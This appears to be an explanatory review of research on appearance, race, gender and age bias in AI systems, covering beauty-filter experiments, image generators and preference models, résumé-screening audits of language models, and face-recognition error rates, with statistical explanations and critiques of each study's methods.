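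In all seven models, the filter changed answers about women more than answers about men. It generally had a larger effect on middle-aged faces than on older ones, and a smaller effect on Asian and Black faces than on others. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the filter may have altered some groups' faces more than others.

Filtering also widened gender gaps in five of the seven models, while it narrowed racial gaps in three and age gaps in one. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters make faces of different races look more alike and make people look younger.

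### What forced choices, small models and filters do to the result

Forcing a choice can amplify a small leaning, as in the earlier example of the cooking photographs. If the filter raises a model's probability for "trustworthy" from 48% to 52%, software that always outputs the more likely answer will switch its reply. The percentages in the table may therefore exaggerate how much the filter changed the model's probabilities. The forced-choice format can't explain the direction of the change, because the questions were the same for both versions of each photograph.

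In ordinary use, a model might reply that nobody can judge honesty from a photograph. Gulati and colleagues defend their format by saying that people use these models for general purposes and expect an answer. This defence is reasonable if a company builds a system that requires a score for every applicant, but weaker for casual conversation with a chatbot.

The models were also small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. The photographs' licences prohibit sending them to commercial services, which ruled out models such as GPT-4. Size made no obvious difference among the seven models. The smallest showed an effect in 89% of scenarios and the largest in 80%, but the lowest figure, 79%, came from the second smallest. This range of sizes is too narrow to support a prediction about much larger systems.

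The most serious difficulty is that the filter changes more than attractiveness. It makes people look younger, so some of the apparent preference for beauty may be a preference for youth. Beauty filters can also smooth or lighten skin, and a model may respond to that directly. Researchers could separate these explanations by editing only skin tone or apparent age. They could also check whether the models' answers changed most for the people whose attractiveness ratings rose most. The models still gave the same person a better judgment when the photograph was retouched, which establishes unequal treatment based on appearance but not which feature caused it.

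In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the visual features that affect how models judge people. They generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one thing at a time, such as glasses, acne, make-up or clothing. Six open models made 25 forced choices about each image. With the unedited faces, age and body type affected the models' choices roughly twice as much as ethnicity or gender, and the models judged elderly and obese people less favourably.

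The edits most affected judgments closely tied to appearance. On average they raised the share of "stylish" answers by 24 percentage points and "wealthy" by 11, but left "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" almost unchanged. This seems to conflict with the filter experiment. One reason is that the average mixes flattering and unflattering edits, which partly cancel out, whereas a beauty filter changes the whole face in one direction. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because when Kolli and colleagues ignored the direction of the changes, judgments about wealth and style were still at least twice as sensitive as those about traits like loyalty. The halo for moral traits evidently depends a good deal on what the experimenter edits.

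Clothing had the largest effects, but the framing changed along with the outfit. Kolli and colleagues warn that the clothing images showed the whole body, while the others showed only the head and shoulders.

The results also cover two generations of Google's Gemma models. An edit changed the answers by 25 points or more in 30% of cases for Gemma 3 and in 13% for Gemma 4. Gemma 4's effects were smaller but followed a similar pattern across the questions. The two versions also differed in size, so the improvement may not come from better training.

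### Tests of commercial models in 2026

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20) to rate the attractiveness of 102 real faces from 1 to 7. They compared the results with existing ratings from 2,513 people. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, so they have a commercial interest in how well chatbots judge attractiveness.

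All four models gave the faces higher scores than people did, averaging between 4.4 and 5.2 against a human average of 3.0. Three of them ranked the faces much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 between their scores and the average human rating. The correlation was 0.58 for the fourth model, Grok, and 0.59 for a typical individual rater.

Human ratings fell by 0.04 points for each year of a face's age, and the models' ratings fell at about the same rate, except for Grok's, which fell slightly more slowly. People rated men 0.65 points lower than women, but the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. The models also rated Black faces about 0.4 points higher, relative to white faces, than people did. The results for race and for older people are less certain because only 13 of the faces were Black and the average age was 28.

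This experiment measured ratings of attractiveness, which a model can give without assuming that attractive people have other virtues. Grandas and colleagues cite experiments by Kramer (2025) that did find a halo effect in ChatGPT, although those experiments relied partly on choices between faces from opposite extremes of each trait. These results make it likely that commercial models have some halo effect, but they provide little evidence of its size in the 2026 versions.

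### Faces made by Stable Diffusion

The same association can appear when a model produces faces instead of judging them. Doh and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with the image generator Stable Diffusion, half with version 2.1 and half with version 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white man or woman, and all but a "neutral" set included an adjective such as "trustworthy" or "unintelligent". The researchers generated 200 images for each combination and cropped them to the face.

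They then turned each face into an embedding and measured whether, say, "trustworthy" Black women lay closer to "attractive" or to "unattractive" Black women. Their measure is

L = average distance to the "unattractive" faces − average distance to the "attractive" faces

If the two average distances were 0.70 and 0.62, L would be 0.08. A positive L means the faces are more like the "attractive" set than the "unattractive" set, and a negative L means the opposite.

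L was positive for faces made with positive adjectives and negative for faces made with negative ones, in both versions and for every group. All the results were statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men. As with the beauty scores on FairFace, significance is easy to reach with so many data points. Comparing 200 faces with 200 others gives 40,000 distances, and distances that share a face are not independent.

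In version 2.1, the neutral faces lay closer to the "unattractive" faces. In version 3.5, neutral women of all three races lay closer to the "attractive" faces, while neutral men did not. Someone who asks version 3.5 for a picture of a woman, without mentioning her looks, would therefore tend to get a face closer to its "attractive" faces than to its "unattractive" ones.

The embeddings could have produced these results, because they came from CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions on the web. If captions often describe the same faces as both "beautiful" and "happy", CLIP may place such faces close together even when they don't look much alike. The same researchers had raised this problem in an earlier study, *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), which tested only version 2.1 and used only CLIP. That study also found an inconsistent pattern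 for white women, some of whose "positive" faces were closer to the "unattractive" set.

For the 2026 paper, Doh and colleagues added a second embedding, ArcFace, which was trained to recognise individual faces without using captions. The link between positive adjectives and attractiveness also appeared in ArcFace, but it was weaker. This result answers the objection about captions well, but the finding about neutral faces held only partly. In a related comparison based on correlations, ArcFace also placed neutral white and Black men slightly closer to the "attractive" faces. The shift was 0.01 for these men and 0.05 to 0.07 for women.

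The second embedding does not rule out another explanation. "Happy" and "attractive" faces may resemble each other because both are young and smiling, a similarity any good embedding would capture. The generator may also make a better-looking picture for any positive word. Doh and colleagues did not ask people to rate the images, so the experiment can't establish whether people would find the "trustworthy" faces more attractive. Human ratings would be the most useful addition.

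### Narrower ages and misclassified women

Version 3.5 produced younger faces than version 2.1 for both sexes, and a narrower range of ages. Positive adjectives tended to produce younger people than negative ones, especially among women. Version 2.1 mostly showed "unhappy" people frowning, while version 3.5 also made them look older and less groomed, and showed unhappy women without make-up. FairFace, a face classifier that may make errors, estimated the ages, and the researchers judged grooming by eye.

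The cause of the change is unclear. An aesthetic filter helped choose the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the documentation for version 3.5 also describes aesthetic ranking. But the training data for version 3.5 are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the ranking contributed.

Doh and colleagues also ran three gender classifiers on the faces. The classifiers recognised most men correctly whatever the adjective, but two of them did badly on women generated from prompts containing a negative word. Among faces from version 2.1, InsightFace labelled 85% of "happy" women as women but only 29% of "unhappy" ones. DeepFace's figures were 69% and 11%. The worst result was InsightFace's on "unhappy" Black women from version 3.5, 1% of whom it labelled as women.

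This test treats the gender given in the prompt as the correct answer. If the generator drew an "unhappy woman" who looked like a man, a classifier that labelled her a man would be marked wrong because of the generator's mistake. FairFace's results suggest that this was not the main problem, since it labelled at least 89% of the women correctly for every adjective. The earlier paper offers a plausible explanation for the other two classifiers' errors. They may rely on make-up around the eyes and lips to recognise women, and many of the "negative" faces had none.

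### How preference training favours attractive faces

Developers often adjust image generators after the main training to produce pictures that people like. They collect human choices between images, train a preference model to predict those choices, and then train the generator to produce images that the model scores highly. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether attractiveness affects each step.

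The researchers first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be of similar technical quality, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. This happened even when they were asked to judge image quality, though the effect was smaller than when they judged by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.

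Preference models showed the same pattern. The researchers edited 40 features of 100 faces. For four of the five models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. Because edits can introduce flaws that affect a score, the researchers also tested one of the models, HPSv3, on real photographs. The correlation was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

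They then used a preference model to steer image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network, trained on human ratings, scored the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. One generator, PixArt-α, followed the prompt at first, and its faces scored 0.15 on average. After 20 rounds of adjustment, the preference model had overridden the prompt and the average had risen to 0.87.

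The same process made faces look younger and more feminine. In a test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed in apparent age looked younger. All 300 faces were white before and after. In another experiment, with a more varied generator, preference training often turned non-white faces into white ones.

### Attempts at mitigation

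Mannering and colleagues also tested a correction for preference scores. It estimates how attractive a face is and adjusts the score accordingly:

adjusted score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The two numbers β₀ and β₁ are chosen by software to make the following total as small as possible:

(adjusted score − original score)² + λ × (information the adjusted score carries about attractiveness)

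The first term keeps the scores close to their original values. The second is zero when a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score, and λ sets its weight. The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000. The correction lowered the highest correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.35 to 0.11.

This repair takes few resources and corrects the scores fairly well, but it depends on the network that estimates attractiveness. If that network underrates older or darker-skinned faces, the correction will contain the same error. The correction may also remove some legitimate information, since a generated face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and a worse image. The test measured only the scores, so it is still unclear whether a generator trained on the corrected scores would produce a wider range of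 faces.

Changing how people give their preferences may work better, because it acts before the bias enters the data. In the editing experiment, ImageReward had the weakest correlation with attractiveness of the preference models, at 0.30. It was trained on preferences from people who described each image and rated its quality before ranking it. Mannering and colleagues think these steps may have focused raters on quality, but ImageReward differs from the other models in other ways too. A fair test would collect preferences for the same images with and without these steps, then train otherwise identical models on the results.

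## Hiring experiments with résumés that differ only in race, gender or age

Most hiring experiments are paired tests, which compare résumés that differ in only one detail, usually the applicant's name. Economists used this method to detect discrimination by human employers, and researchers now use it on language models that screen applicants. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names, but later models mostly show no clear racial gap or a small one in the other direction. The results on age are less certain because it is hard to change an applicant's age without also changing their experience.

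### From employers to language models

For their 2004 paper *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They gave some résumés names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the first group and 6.5% of the second.

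Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the gap in that experiment as 1.6 percentage points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports it as 2.1 points, probably without that adjustment. It also cites a meta-analysis in which human employers discriminated against older and less attractive candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

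A researcher can send a language model the same résumé under two different names and compare its decisions, because the model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition. Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each one, they invented four pairs of candidates, matched on education, work history, age and gender but with different names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs.

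### Counting the pairs with different decisions

Suppose that out of n pairs, both candidates get a "yes" in a pairs, only the white-named candidate does in b pairs, and only the Black-named candidate does in c pairs. The gap between the two success rates is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

Only pairs in which the two candidates receive different decisions, called discordant pairs, contribute to the gap between the groups. If both candidates succeed, their results cancel out, and if both fail, the pair adds nothing to either group's successes.

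GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose the white-named candidate 953 times and the Black-named candidate 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. The expected count would be 698 for each side, with a standard deviation of about 19, so 953 is almost 14 standard deviations too high. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which turns this comparison into one number:

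χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

By the same arithmetic, a small study can miss a real gap. With 200 résumé pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo would produce about 12 discordant pairs, split roughly 8 to 4. Twelve tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and about 8,000 for the smaller gap in GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model.

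A model can have a gap near zero and still change its decisions when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, changed its decision in 11.7% of pairs, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. Some of these changes may be noise. Gao and colleagues used the setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, but Keita and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Submitting the same name twice would show how many of the changes are noise.

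### The reversal after 2023

The table shows gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means that a model favoured white-coded or male-coded names, and a negative gap means that it favoured Black-coded or female-coded names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | −0.16 | −0.53 |
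| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | −1.60 | −0.67 |
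| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Given the number of models tested, gaps of 0.40 points or less could be due to chance. By that standard, seven of the 13 later models favoured Black-coded names and the other six had no clear racial gap. Of the 12 later models with gender results, nine favoured women and three had no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers. This comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because its answer was "yes" for 91% of candidates. Its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The difference looks bigger among rejections, since the model rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones. The largest gap in the table was Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap in favor of women. Because that model advanced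 only about a quarter of candidates, the impact ratio for men was about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

GPT-oss-120b's results suggest that small changes in the materials can matter a lot. Its output was "yes" for 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were supposedly the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The claim of a reversal also depends on a single model from 2023. Some older research supports the claim. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, and the models tended to favour white applicants. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, and only one of them found racial and gender bias, which was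 extensive. The other found neither.

For gender, the division between 2023 models and later ones looks doubtful. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports a 2024 thesis's experiments on seven older models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Averaged over all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé.

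### Is later training the cause?

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then adjust it to produce what people prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo learned to copy discrimination in human writing during the first stage. They think further training then pushed later models towards favouring minority and female names, and better training has since moved them towards neutrality.

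OpenAI's models fit this account. The three that Gao and colleagues use as their example have racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14, in order of release. Across the whole panel, models that favour Black-coded names also tend to favour women, as they might if one kind of training caused both. But the trend towards neutrality does not hold throughout the panel. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, yet their gaps are −3.01 and −0.16.

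The models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of later training. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after that training. Until someone does this, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Why experiments disagree

Some screening software ranks résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of the job description, instead of asking a model for a decision. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models this way in 2024. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that the models favored white-associated names over Black-associated names in 85% of tests, and that the bias was most extreme against Black men. Keita and colleagues add that the models favored female-associated names in only 11% of cases. These percentages show how often the models favored one group, not by how much.

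This looks like the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found, but the systems and tasks were different. Developers train chatbots to give people acceptable answers, but they don't train embedding models this way. A chatbot could therefore have learned to avoid marking down Black applicants while an embedding model from the same period still did.

Averages can also hide bias against particular groups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, not separate gaps for men and women, so they can't rule out a similar pattern.

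The measured bias also depends on whether models compare candidates or rate them separately. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the female-named candidate 56.9% of the time. When they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average score was only 0.09 standard deviations higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, a lead that small would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs. Either comparing candidates directly increases the preference for women, or a ten-point scale is too coarse to record all of it.

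Rozado also found that models chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a bigger effect than gender had. Each name appeared once in each position, so the order can't explain the preference for women. But in a product that always lists applicants in the same order, position could determine more choices than gender does.

### Company details and selectivity

Most experiments use short, artificial instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts containing details that an employer might include. They changed the names on real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four openly available models had racial gaps below about two points.

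The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gap disappeared when commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

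Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the same direction Gao and colleagues found in later models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but removing it made little difference. All their prompts included a warning against discrimination, which may have contributed.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision about 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

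Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. While the model reads a résumé, the method applies this correction:

new numbers = old numbers − (position along u − midpoint) × u

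This places every applicant halfway between the two groups along that direction. The correction, also applied to gender, usually reduced the gaps to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a commercial provider usually lacks.

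*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) found only very small gaps by race and gender in three newer models, even when it tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". One model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status. These more reassuring results may come from the newer models or from the different prompts, and only a test of the same models with both sets of prompts could settle which.

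### Equal scores from a model that can't judge résumés

*Minimal But Conditional* also checked that its models could distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Webster's experiment shows why this check is necessary. He asked free versions of eight AI services to score three invented résumés from 1 to 100, changing only the name and email address.

The fast version of Grok 3 gave the finance and human-resources résumés the same average score under every kind of name. Webster then submitted résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human-resources post, Grok gave 92 to the human-resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager with a degree in graphic design, and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24. Grok treated the names equally because it gave nearly everyone a high score, so its ratings would be almost useless to an employer.

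The other services differed in the size and direction of their bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weakest résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than with "Name Redacted", for all six combinations of race and gender. Mistral's chatbot marked down white men applying for the human-resources job by about six points. Three résumés are too few to rank the services, but the results show that one service's bias does not reliably predict another's.

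### Women get more interviews but lower pay

Gerszberg and colleagues tested seven models and found that they were more likely to hire women than men and rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. Across all industries, the difference in pay was less than three cents on the dollar.

Keita and colleagues studied five models' salary estimates for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

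Names were not the only difference between these versions. A woman's résumé might describe her as "understanding" and a "people manager", while the matching man's résumé called him "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 résumés and four models, in which they combined male and female names with both kinds of wording. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

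| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

The wording raised the estimates in every model. When the models played the senior expert, the wording still had an effect in all four, but the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only in Llama.

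In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for men, although it had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. The second experiment removes this apparent contradiction, because the model no longer favours men when the wording is held constant.

Some of Gerszberg and colleagues' models show the same contradiction, even though they were given résumés that differed only in names or pronouns. A model asked for a salary may partly predict what people like the applicant earn, and women working full-time in the United States earned about 84 cents for every dollar paid to men in 2024. Hiring decisions have no comparable figure for a model to copy. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, an audit of a tool's interview decisions would reveal little about the salaries it suggests.

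Racial differences in the salary estimates varied more between models. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant in GPT-3.5 and none were in Llama. These comparisons are harder to interpret because models asked to identify the applicant's group labelled the white versions as white only 8% of the time.

### Experiments on age

Researchers can change an applicant's apparent gender through names and pronouns while keeping the qualifications the same. Age is harder to isolate because a 55-year-old usually has more experience than a 25-year-old, and a realistic résumé would include it. If researchers remove the extra experience, the older applicant's résumé leaves decades unexplained.

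*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), first examines the material that models learn from, and finds that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The pattern also held for celebrities whose real ages were known, so errors in judging age from a face can't explain it. On the film site IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on average.

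The images also affected what people believed. In an experiment with 459 Americans, those who found a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who found a picture of a man did.

Guilbeault and colleagues then asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT scored these and other generated résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

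This is good evidence that the model associates women with youth, but weaker evidence that it prefers older people, because the older applicants' résumés also differed in content, including experience. The models in *Minimal But Conditional* also seemed to prefer older candidates, but most of the effect came from how the researchers had built the résumés, and only a modest preference remained when the prompt was casual.

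Researchers can vary an applicant's apparent age without changing their experience by using names that were popular in different generations. *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested 117 American names on six models and found that older-sounding names did better for senior roles. However, a name is a weak clue to age.

Other researchers have asked models about age directly. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models rejected the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. But in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham (2026) told ChatGPT that she wanted technology workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and it suggested people aged 21 to 45. Some months later it suggested people in their 30s to 50s. Her wording may have prompted a stereotype, and a few conversations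 can't show how common it is. A model's answers about age may also differ from how it scores résumés.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) analysed shortlisting records from a public employment agency and found a pattern similar to the one in ChatGPT's scores. Applicants aged 16 to 25 had the lowest shortlisting rate and those aged 46 to 55 the highest. The gap between men and women was also largest in the older group, at 13.3% against 10.4%. These were real applicants with different qualifications, so the figures can't establish that age or gender caused the differences.

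On this evidence, language models don't generally reject older applicants the way human employers often do. The more consistent finding is that older women gain less from their age than older men do. The evidence is too limited to conclude that older applicants are safe from discrimination in automated screening, because few of these experiments separate age from experience and none tests a commercial hiring product.

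### What names cannot reveal about products in use

A name can suggest social class, region or immigrant background as well as race. Webster therefore treats his results as responses to everything a name conveys. If a model gives lower scores to résumés with one set of names associated with Black people, it may be responding partly to class, and another set of names could produce a different result.

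A résumé can reveal a person's race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models then favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. A test that changes only names would miss this effect. It could also miss the bias in a system like the one Amazon abandoned, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

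Paired résumés give both candidates the same qualifications, so they don't measure the effects of unequal opportunity. For example, a hiring product that gives extra points for a degree from a famous university could pass the paired test by treating Emily and Lakisha identically whenever their résumés match. It could still fail the four-fifths rule by selecting Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of white applicants, because a smaller share of Black applicants attended such universities.

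Webster cites a study of about 400,000 candidates on a commercial hiring platform, conducted by people connected with the platform. The impact ratio for Black compared with white candidates was 0.93. Unlike the results of a name experiment, this figure describes real applicants, but it doesn't show whether the system would treat two equally qualified people alike.

Commercial products also have their own instructions, cut-offs and additional training, which vendors rarely publish. A few extra lines in a prompt can create a gap of several points, as the tests with company details showed. Experiments on public chatbots therefore can't settle the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* that a vendor's screening software disadvantages Black, female and older applicants. An auditor with access to a product could run the same paired test on it, using the employer's real job descriptions and cut-off, but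 would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the underlying model, since even models from the same company can have quite different gaps.

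## Accuracy tests of face recognition by race, sex and age

Researchers can measure how often a face-recognition system is wrong, and compare its error rates between groups, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Hiring decisions are harder to check, since an employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant could have done the job. With good photographs, the best current face-recognition systems seldom fail to match two pictures of the same person in any group. But they mistake strangers for each other far more often in some groups than in others. This difference matters most when police search a database of millions of faces.

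### Classifying, verifying and searching

People use "face recognition" loosely for three tasks. Classification assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, without establishing whose face it is. Verification compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as at an automatic passport gate. Identification compares one photograph, called the probe, with a database and returns a list of candidates.

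The best-known study in this field, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested only gender classification. It ran three commercial classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two photographs of her correctly, but later writers often cite the study as evidence about identifying people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), for example, lists its findings among the harms of facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms, advised caution in drawing conclusions from studies like *Gender Shades*, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial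 biometrics*.

### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

To verify an identity, a system compares the embeddings of two photographs and reports a match if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold causes fewer false matches but more missed ones. Organisations usually set the threshold according to how much security or convenience they want (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026).

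Suppose that the similarity scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve centred on 0, measured in standard deviations. Group B's curve has the same shape but is centred on 0.5, because the system scores pairs of its members as slightly more alike. Two photographs of the same person score 7 on average in both groups.

| Threshold | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | B ÷ A | Missed matches |
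| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 290,000 | 12 | 2.3% |

A small difference between two groups' average similarity scores becomes a large relative difference in their false match rates, because only the few pairs of different people who score above the threshold count as false matches. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate for both groups but increases the ratio between them. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of harm without the rates themselves.

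Searching a database multiplies the risk. If the false match rate is f and the database holds N strangers, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

In a search of 10,000 faces with a threshold of 4, the chance of at least one false match is 27% for someone in group A and 90% for someone in group B. Either group could still use the same system to unlock a phone without much trouble.

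### NIST's tests since 2019

NIST has tested face recognition since 1999 on non-public photographs, such as mugshots and visa photos, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). Its 2019 report on demographic effects used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (2019). NIST measured false and missed matches in both verification and database search.

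Verification algorithms produced up to 100 times as many false matches for people from East Africa as for the baseline group. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, correctly replied that nearly all the false match rates were below 1%, except for people from Somalia. That is reassuring for someone at a passport gate, but a search of 10,000 strangers' faces at a 1% false match rate would return about 100 false matches.

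Missed matches have since become rare on good photographs. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* reports that modern systems miss fewer than 1% of true matches, even at a threshold that allows fewer than one false match in a million. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that many algorithms find 98% to 99% of true matches in every demographic group at a somewhat looser threshold.

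The gaps in false match rates have not closed in the same way. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the worst group's rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, although the absolute difference is often under one percentage point. NIST last updated the summary table on its *FRTE Demographics* page in March 2025. That month's top-performing system had a false match rate for women over 65 from West Africa that was 358 times its rate for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The article credits the figure to the Federation of American Scientists.

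At this ratio, if the best group's rate were one in a million, the worst group's would be about one in 2,800. The ratio compares two extreme groups, so it doesn't describe the gap between Black and white people in general. It also doesn't show that the gap has grown since 2019, because dividing people by age, sex and region at once produces more extreme groups. It is evidence against the claim in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences, at least for current verification systems.

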